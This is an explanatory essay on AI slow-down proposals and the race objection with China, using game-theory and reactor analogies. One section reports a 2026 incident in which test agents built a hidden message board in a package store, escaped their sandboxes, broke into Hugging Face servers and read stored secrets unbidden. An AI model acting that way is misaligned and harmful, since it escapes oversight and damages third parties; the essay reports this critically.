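# Whether AI safety can be judged apart from economic and technological competition

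## Proposals to slow AI down and the objection from competition

Slowing down AI development means deliberately reducing the pace at which the most capable AI systems improve. People in the industry call these systems, and the few companies that build them, the frontier. Researchers and campaigners have argued for slowing down since at least 2022 because they fear that the systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to say much the same. The most common objection is that a rival, usually China, would carry on and get ahead.

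### What counts as a slow-down

Proposals to slow AI down vary widely in size. One of the smallest is a waiting period that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on more capable successors. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

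Other proposals have no end date. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits to capability and stay below them until researchers can monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not say where the first limit should be. The most restrictive proposals are an outright ban on some kinds of system and a treaty under which governments hold down the overall rate of AI progress. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reports that Amodei ranks such a treaty as the hardest agreement to reach.

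In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace describes several ways AI could slow down. Progress could slow generally, for instance because funding falls; people and money could shift from riskier work to other work; or one category of work could halt until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Such a halt could be permanent if the systems turned out to be inherently dangerous, and it could leave most AI research unaffected.

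A slow-down is unilateral when one company or country makes it alone, and coordinated when all the main competitors make it together. Anthropic's six-week delay is unilateral. Amodei called it "very substantial" because, he said, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This gap, called the lead, is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, likewise said that the pause set it back competitively. In a coordinated slow-down, all the competitors lose time, but none has to lose its position relative to the others if they all comply. Such an agreement therefore needs verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes this point about both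 companies and countries.

### Technical risk and the Hugging Face break-in

Technical risk is the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe because its makers cannot make it do what they intend or cannot stop it. It is distinct from the risks of a terrorist using a perfectly obedient system and of mass unemployment, though all three come up in arguments about slowing down. Alignment means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its makers intend. It is difficult partly because developers reward a model for results during training, and the model can learn to get the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

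Several companies have said they aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. People can usually correct or switch off a misaligned system that is weaker than they are, but they may be unable to do so with one that outperforms them at everything. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argue that even a well-aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

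Both parts of technical risk appeared in a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, inside isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and mostly from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both barriers. Since May, agents in training had been using an internal store of software packages as a message board, leaving files that other agents found and answered. They also reached the internet through this store. Engineers rebuilt the store in early July after an outage, which wiped the message board before they knew what it meant, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

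The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. They broke in from 11 July onwards, using publicly exposed login details and previously unknown security flaws. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents on 20 July.

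Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside service was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went on. These actions did not help the agents either. Most already had the answer they needed and kept going because they had read in a published description of the test that the scoring also checked how a solver had found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered.

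The incident did little damage, and OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet, a forecast the incident cannot confirm. The incident does show that current systems can escape containment in pursuit of something their makers never wanted. It is also hard to blame on one careless company, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that some of their models broke into real systems during tests.

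### From Grace's essay to the calls of 2026

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, people worried about AI mostly did not discuss slowing it down. She found this odd. Many of them thought that AI might kill everyone and had spent some fifteen years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a safe superhuman machine, yet they dismissed the idea of not building the dangerous machine as unrealistic. She had heard them argue, among other things, that the careful side would lose an arms race, that nobody can coordinate the whole world, and that asking for restraint would turn AI researchers, often friends, into enemies. She answered that restraint is ordinary. Human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research have all gone more slowly than they could have, for reasons of safety or ethics, and often without a treaty. She did not claim to know that any particular measure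 was a good idea, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" rather than "of course not".

Her essay also contains a toy game about competition. Two players each own ten units of value, and each may spend one unit on building. If only one builds, that player takes everything the other has. Building is then the better move whatever the other does, as in the usual picture of an arms race. Grace then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything. If that chance is 50 per cent, building alone brings an expected loss of one unit, so a player whose opponent holds back should hold back too. If the opponent builds, building brings an expected loss of six units and holding back a loss of ten, so the player should build. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and do what the other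 does if it is in between. Grace says that she made the numbers up, so 45 per cent is not a real threshold, but even in this simple model, whether a rival is a reason to hurry depends on how dangerous the technology is.

The idea reached the newspapers three months later, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted a coordinated pause that was public and verifiable and included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No pause followed,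 and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that competition had locked the companies in a "race to the bottom".

Competition may not be the whole explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. On that view, even if every laboratory had signed the letter, they would have learned little about those dangers during the six months.

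The Future of Life Institute's next large appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), set no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Such a ban could in principle last for ever, but it would allow other AI work to continue.

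In 2026, people inside the companies took up the subject. Anthropic asked the major laboratories in June to consider a coordinated pause. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked for less than the 2023 signatories had. They wanted the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools the world would need to slow AI down if it had to. They said these tools were missing because of competition, which puts "each company—and country" under pressure not to slow down alone. Their agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but still signed, preferring a planned approach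 to a panicked one.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face break-in and recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He believed this process had sped up sharply since the summer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He used "pacing" to mean slowing the rate of improvement to allow time to make each model safe, and said explicitly that he did not mean halting training. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, observes that eleven weeks later there was a voluntary accord at the White House but no new law. By then Amodei and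 OpenAI's leaders were publishing further appeals.

### The race objection

The race objection is that if one competitor slows down, the others will continue and get ahead. On this view, slowing down is therefore wrong, because it changes who builds the most powerful AI without preventing anyone from building it.

The objection from competition can refer to two different kinds of competition. One is between companies. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Investors add to the pressure. AI shares fell in September when the heads of the companies called for a slow-down, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest such offering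 in history.

The other competition is between states, chiefly the United States and China. The White House does not want to lose its edge over China, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists this among the obstacles to any joint slow-down. China has called the American talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

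People often switch between competition among companies and competition among countries without saying so, and the two have different remedies. An American law that binds every American developer could in principle settle the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. It would not bind a laboratory in China, so someone who fears China can accept everything Martin says about the companies and still object. A company that cites China as its reason for not slowing down may be more worried about a competitor in the same city.

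One reply to the objection is to set the rival aside and first settle how dangerous the technology is. This is attractive because, in Grace's game, nobody should build if the danger is high enough, whatever anyone else does. But the reply could fail over a wide middle range of danger, where the right move depends on the opponent. Can anyone judge the safety of AI, and whether to slow it down, apart from the competition to build it? And would the case for slowing down be any stronger if there were no rival?

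## Four things that separating safety from competition can mean

Setting the rival aside can mean just leaving the rival out of an argument. It can also mean the stronger claim that competition does not affect the danger, that it does not affect the best decision, or that governments can deal with the danger and the competition separately. People shift from one of these meanings to another, which is easier to see in a less heated case than AI. For example, two rival countries might each be building a power station around a new reactor design that nobody has yet run at full power.

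### A reactor in two rival countries

Separation in argument means asking how dangerous the technology is without asking who else is building it. An engineer in one of the countries studies the drawings, works out what happens when a pump fails, and puts the chance of a serious accident at 10 per cent if the plant opens this year and 2 per cent if it opens after two more years of tests. Her estimates don't depend on the other country, and an engineer there could find a mistake about the pumps or in the arithmetic as easily as a colleague at home could.

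She held the amount of testing fixed, first at none and then at two years, without asking why the government might choose either. This is slightly different from assuming that there was no rival reactor programme. Each of her figures therefore depends on an assumed amount of testing, and the rivalry may well determine how much testing actually happens.

Separation in cause is the factual claim that competition does not change the size of the danger. It would be true of the reactor if the danger came from a flaw that no test could reveal, or if a regulator insisted on the two years and nobody could hurry him. It is false if a minister hears that the rival will open in the spring and cancels the tests, raising the chance of an accident from 2 to 10 per cent. Competition might also reduce the danger, for instance if the rival opened early and had a minor accident that exposed the fault in time.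 Caution can affect competition in turn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a campaign to pause AI could intensify competition between states by drawing attention to the technology's importance.

Separation in decision means that the best pace is the same whatever the rival does. Whether the reactor decision is separable in this sense depends on the gains and losses from competition as well as the engineer's figures. Suppose that an accident would lose the country 100 units and harm nobody abroad, and ignore the value of the electricity lost by waiting. The expected loss is 10 if the country opens the reactor now and 2 if it tests first, so the tests are worth 8. If the country gains nothing by opening before a rival that tests, and loses 5 in orders by testing while the rival opens now, it should test whatever the rival does, since 8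 is more than 5. If falling behind would instead lose it 20, it should test when the rival tests and open now when the rival does. If getting ahead would also gain it 20, it should open now in either case.

The reactor is equally dangerous in all three versions. In the last version the country can ignore its rival and should rush, so separability does not favour caution. In Grace's game, too, a player can ignore the opponent when the danger is either low enough or high enough. A rival also affects how long a leading AI company's pause can last. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a company to use its lead to take extra precautions, but such a pause no longer serves its purpose once a competitor catches up.

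Separation in policy means that rivals cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. The two countries could report every failed valve to each other and admit each other's inspectors, and still compete for export orders. This is easy as long as they can share safety knowledge without sharing commercial knowledge. It gets harder if a better cooling system also lets the reactor run hotter and produce more power to sell, because an engineer who explains the system for safety's sake also reveals how to make the plant more profitable. In AI, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend their largest training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to confirm it.

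### Why one kind of separation does not bring the others

The engineer's 10 per cent figure can be exactly right even if the minister cut the tests because of the rival, the best opening date depends on the rival's date, and the two governments no longer speak. In that case, safety is separate from competition in argument but not in the other three senses.

Whether competition affects the risk is also a separate question from whether it affects the decision. In the example with numbers, nothing the rival did changed the 10 per cent or the 2 per cent, but with 20 units at stake the country still had to take the rival's actions into account. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the rivalry makes the builders careless, so that opening early now carries a 40 per cent chance of an accident, while two years of tests would still bring it down to 2. The tests are now worth 38 units, more than the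 20 the country stands to lose by coming second, so it should test whatever its rival does.

Cooperation on safety does not guarantee a good decision about pace, either. Two countries can exchange every report on faulty valves and still race ahead without waiting for the valves to be replaced. Cooperation is also not required for a good decision, since countries that share nothing may both find that waiting is best.

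So a sound estimate of the risk does not settle what to do. An early example from the AI debate is Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, which replied in 2023 to the claim that America could not slow down because of China. Most of its argument takes China into account, but it ends by remarking that falling into chaos would be bad for America whatever happened to China. That remark is a separation in argument, and it is hard to dispute. It leaves open whether an American slow-down would prevent the chaos, and what America would lose by slowing down if Chinese laboratories carried on.

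The country still needs the estimate. Without the 10 and the 2, it could not know that the tests were worth 8, and would have nothing to weigh against the lost orders.

### The case for taking one question at a time

Bostrom defends this kind of division in his paper, which asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He thinks that analysing every side of the problem is possibly infeasible and certainly too much for one paper, so he examines some of the trade-offs from one perspective at a time. He leaves out the interests of future generations, along with more exotic matters such as whether we live in a simulation. He calls the exotic matters "relevant and important" but harder to analyse, and he expects that including them from the start would obscure some simpler points. For most of the paper he also treats the date of superintelligence as something one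 person could set, which excludes competition from the analysis.

Dividing a problem helps only if someone can put the parts together again. For the reactor, this is simple if competition doesn't affect the danger. Someone can multiply the chance of an accident by the harm it would do, for both the untested and tested versions, and compare the difference with the loss from coming second. If competition does affect the danger, the engineer has to give a separate risk estimate for each amount of testing that the race might leave time for. That is more work, but she can still do it without taking a view on who ought to win.

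Another argument for isolation is that it helps people judge the risk honestly. Someone who badly wants their country to win has a motive to find the risk small, and someone who hates the race has a motive to find it large. Asking about the risk separately makes it a little harder for either of them to let their wishes decide their estimate. Psychologists have studied a similar problem called belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because you already believe its conclusion. Lucy Keer's blog post *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (Drossbucket, 2019) gives a standard example: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things. Most university students wrongly judge this to be valid. Hardly anyone accepts the same argument about mice: all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects.

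*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) reports that people of higher cognitive ability suppress the bias only when the experimenter explicitly tells them to reason logically. This gives some support for making the separation explicit rather than trusting experts to manage it silently. The support is indirect, because the experiments used short puzzles and concerned what people already believed, while the worry about AI concerns what people want.

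### Cognitive decoupling

All this calls for a mental skill known as cognitive decoupling. Evans and Stanovich define it as "the ability to distinguish supposition from belief" and to run thought experiments that help with a choice. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies reasoning, took the term from a 1987 paper on how small children pretend. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still believes it is a banana. On this account, she makes a mental copy of that belief and changes only the copy, so she can talk into the banana without becoming confused about what it is. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, consider the ability to keep the copy separate the key feature of slow, deliberate thinking and a basic requirement for hypothetical reasoning. Keer doubts that minds work by copying statements like this,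 though she thinks people do differ in the skill.

Sarah Constantin summarised Stanovich's idea as the ability to block out context and follow formal rules, in a passage quoted in Drossbucket's *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018). The blogger John Nerst later made the term popular and used it more broadly, applying it to public controversies. People he calls high-decouplers habitually consider an idea apart from its context, as scientists do when they isolate a variable. They feel that once a speaker has said "by X I don't mean Y", others must judge the claim on its own. Novelists, journalists and politicians mostly work with an idea's associations and implications instead. Keer thinks that Stanovich and Nerst describe roughly the same mechanism and differ mainly in emphasis. Stanovich was concerned with keeping a specific supposition apart from a specific belief, and Nerst with separating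 an idea from everything it suggests.

Both kinds of decoupling come up in arguments about AI. A researcher needs only Stanovich's kind to estimate how dangerous a model would be if its makers had a year to test it. If she then says on television that she is discussing the danger and taking no position on China, she is asking several million people for Nerst's kind, and many of them will still hear a position on China. They are not necessarily reasoning badly, because public claims about risk do affect policy, and a listener may reasonably want to know what policy this one could lead to.

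*Decoupling in International Business* defines economic decoupling as the weakening of interdependence between two nations or blocs, and describes it as already under way between China and the United States. It can be reversed, as when the United States rebuilt close ties with Britain, Germany and Japan after deep ruptures (Nanyang Technological University, 2025). Cutting trade ties does not separate safety from competition. The two countries with reactors could stop selling each other steel and keep racing, with less contact between their engineers than before.

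### Losing the assumption on the way to the reader

The main objection to isolating a factor is that people repeat the resulting answer without the assumption it depends on, and soon treat it as a plain statement about the world.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes this complaint in *Full speed ahead!* about Bostrom's paper, which he reads as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence. He calls the passage in which Bostrom limits himself to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who finds the result reckless by saying he was only working out where one perspective leads. Haggstrom still holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which perspective to publish now and which to leave for later work that may never appear. He also dreads policymakers taking the paper literally.

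Haggstrom plainly dislikes the conclusion, but that is not his only reason. In a 2016 book, he also worried that politicians might take literally an earlier calculation of Bostrom's, which pointed towards extreme caution. In that calculation, lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

Responses to the new paper give mixed evidence on whether readers overlook its restriction to existing people. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on a widely read economics blog, shared the abstract with that restriction intact. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) presented the paper as "a striking evolution in his thinking", although Bostrom had only worked out one perspective and postponed the other. Two examples, one of them from a minor magazine,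 are too few to show how often readers miss the restriction.

Bostrom's own wording makes the loss more likely. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but then gives a six-word practical upshot, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which also appears in the abstract. The abstract opens by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, with no "if". Its next sentence names the moral assumption about whose interests count, but the abstract never mentions the knob. Bostrom explains only near the end of the paper that nobody has full control over the timing and that work stopped in one place may move to less cooperative states. Someone who reads only the abstract will therefore not learn that he left out the competitors.

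Isolating factors is still worthwhile. A reader can mistake an author's supposition for a belief, which is the same confusion that decoupling prevents in one person's thinking. The remedy is to repeat the condition whenever one repeats the result. In the example, two more years of tests would make the reactor five times safer whatever the neighbours do. The country should therefore take the two years if it has no neighbours, but if it would lose 20 units by coming second, it should take them only if the neighbours wait too.

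## The race objection, premise by premise

In September 2026, three senior US officials gave versions of the race objection within a week. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said on 8 September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who accepted "some guardrails" but did not want America to "lose our edge in the global competition on this with China".

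Trump also opposes slowing down because he doesn't believe in the danger. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, in The Straits Times, reports that he called it "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Someone who thinks this doesn't need the race objection, because they would see no point in slowing down even if China did not exist. Amodei does believe in the danger but still accepts much of the objection. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He concludes that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

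Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains the reasoning behind these fears in more detail. It describes two possible versions of the year 2028. In one, the American government has stopped chip smuggling, barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad and curbed the copying of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use that time to set the rules. In the other, the government has done none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster in its economy and army, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world.

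Anthropic wrote these scenarios to argue for tighter controls on chips and copying, which would also hold back its own competitors. The paper does not discuss slowing down American development, but it warns that in a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. A large lead is therefore partly a way to give companies time to be careful. Trump wants to keep the lead, while Amodei, four months after this paper, wanted to give up some of it for the sake of caution.

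As an argument against slowing down, the objection depends on four premises: that China is pursuing the same goal, that America would lose its lead by slowing down, that China would not slow down as well, and that China getting there first would be worse than the extra danger of hurrying. The premises don't have to be certain, because a moderate chance of a terrible outcome can be reason enough to act, but the objection fails if any one is clearly false.

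### Whether China is pursuing the same goal

Many people in Washington believe that China is racing America to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of this belief. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American companies soon began using it to seek government money and oppose regulation. That year Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that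 told Californians a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

A claim can serve the people who make it and still be true, and Transformer grants that some of them sincerely believe it. The Chinese government's stated aims are better evidence. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is mainly a plan for spreading AI through existing industries, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state drive for AGI would require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the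 Brookings Institution, similarly told Congress in written testimony that the national programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote a paper on the subject with Transformer's author and others, objects above all to the idea of a race for decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He calls this idea a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though China is racing for such a lead, Chinese officials may decide to start.

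The blogger Scott Alexander agrees that China's leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence, but he still thinks there is a race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he describes a Chinese fast-follower strategy. China would spend about ten years catching up in chips while accepting models one or two years behind America's. It would try to win by putting its weaker AI into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting while America used its better AI to answer questions from data centres.

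Government plans also leave out much of what Chinese companies are doing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and a share sale at a time when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast episode from July, mentions several new Chinese models approaching trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Many people outside China had thought nobody could develop such models on Chinese hardware. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army has bought commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

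The evidence supports a modest form of the premise. Chinese companies are building ever more capable general models, and the state would use them. This is enough to raise the objection, since a company can build something dangerous without a national plan to do so. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is already racing to build superintelligence, with China gaining a month for every month America loses. But strategy papers can go out of date quickly. A government that regarded AI as a kind of electricity may change its view after seeing a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview independently find software flaws and combine them into attacks.

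### How large the lead is and how much a slow-down would use

The most direct measures of the gap compare test results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 Epoch put the lag of open models, which anyone can download and run, at four months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

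Epoch's index goes by public release dates. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the true gap may be larger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, a personal estimate. The figure for open models compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, and Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models closed. The cyber figure covers one skill, though a dangerous one.

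None of these figures measures how much use a country gets out of its models. According to data from the measurement company Larridin, cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), some Chinese models can handle about 75 per cent of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the cost of American ones. America keeps its advantage on the hardest tasks. Those tasks matter most if the worry is about who first builds superintelligence, but the gap may already be unimportant for who has the best factory software.

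"Seven months behind" is also ambiguous. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current position, and it determines whether there is time to wait. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, because the other requires a forecast. The two are equal if both sides move at the same steady speed. If American progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei believes, China could need much longer than seven months to repeat America's last seven months of progress. It could also need less, since following is easier than leading. Opinion on the size of the gap has moved both ways. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission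 that advises Congress on China, describes a gap that narrowed dramatically in 2025. In July, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, Brookings reported that the gap looked much smaller than people had thought.

America's advantage in computing power is much clearer. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures differ mainly because the first compares countries, the second leading laboratories, and the third one year's output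 of two manufacturers. None of them measures how well anyone uses the chips. Chinese companies have found ways to get more out of theirs, but so have American companies, which can run more experiments to look for such methods.

A slowdown of one or two years is long compared with most of these gaps. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is seven months and Chinese companies keep up their pace, a one-year delay would put them five months ahead, and a two-year delay would put them 17 months ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the lead. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less than half, but waiting after every new model would soon add up.

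Amodei's answer is to widen the lead. He wants America and its allies to restrict chip sales, stop smuggling and protect their models from theft, and he thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years, as Kumari reports. But he also fears that a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away. Unless the controls work much sooner than three to five years from now, America would have to slow down with roughly the lead it has now.

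Parrack thinks this lead is enough because he sees computing power, rather than the few months between models, as America's real advantage. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research work cannot be divided perfectly among more machines, so the American laboratory's research is only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as these figures suggest, the American laboratory could give up half its computing power and still do research about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese one. America could therefore let its lead in models shrink while it worked on safety and still outpace China afterwards.

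Most of the computing power would also remain free for other work. Suppose America has nine units and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. That leaves America 8.5 units for running AI in its economy and armed forces and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow progress much anyway, since accidents have already forced OpenAI to pause training and cancel a release.

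This is a good reason to think America could recover from losing some of its lead, but it is less reassuring about falling behind. The figure of 1.9 assumes equally capable AI on both sides, and if China were ahead, its AI researchers would be more capable. The argument also depends on export controls holding and China not stealing the models. Parrack himself says the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal most of it overnight, and he counts time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down.

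Alexander's estimate is far smaller, but it covers a different cost, that of complying with laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and tell the government if they could. To estimate the cost of the tests, he used two nonprofits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same, or 0.1 per cent of a training cost for GPT-6 that he put at $25 billion at least. People in AI laboratories told him that delay, staff and complexity would bring the total to about 1 per cent. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1 per cent.

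Alexander calculates that this would reduce America's advantage in computing power from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. He thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the fall from 10 to 9.8 would shorten it by about three to six days. By the same conversion, a fall from tenfold to twofold, which he says large sales of advanced chips to China could cause, would shorten it by 8 to 17 months. He is puzzled that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support such sales.

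Astral Codex Ten therefore doesn't support a two-year pause by America alone. Alexander discusses a pause separately, and says most of its supporters want all countries to pause together. He concedes that the Chinese threat would be a relevant objection if safety rules became strong enough to slow American AI substantially and China had solved its chip shortage. For now, whistleblower protection would set America back by less than a week in its competition with China.

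### Whether China would slow down too

China's government has shown no wish to slow down AI development at America's suggestion. But if Chinese progress depends on American progress, an American slowdown could slow China too, even if no one there chose it.

Chinese AI progress depends on America partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since late 2024. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. The companies also learn which methods are worth trying, and buy training materials a few months later at a much lower price.

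The Institute for Progress has tried to estimate how much this helps. It calculates that 16 times the computing power should give America a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch observes. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not benefit from following America. The exact effects of computing power and distillation are uncertain because evidence on distillation is scarce, and the Institute had to rely on sources such as DeepSeek's published experiments.

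If these estimates are even roughly right, the simple subtraction above is too pessimistic. A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but then has nobody left to copy. The blog post *America First* argues that if Chinese laboratories depend on American models for progress, they will not necessarily take over when those models improve more slowly. If America stopped for two years, Chinese companies might close the seven-month gap quickly by learning from the best American models. They would then have to do their own research with about a ninth of America's computing power. At the end of the two years they might still be ahead, but probably by less than 17 months.

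ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. If the government limited the computing power that companies spend on development, or their use of AI to do AI research, America would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all. If companies kept building at full speed but held each new model back for an extra six months, China would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all. The second policy would preserve much more of the lead because it isn't really a slowdown, as AI would still improve just as fast inside the companies.

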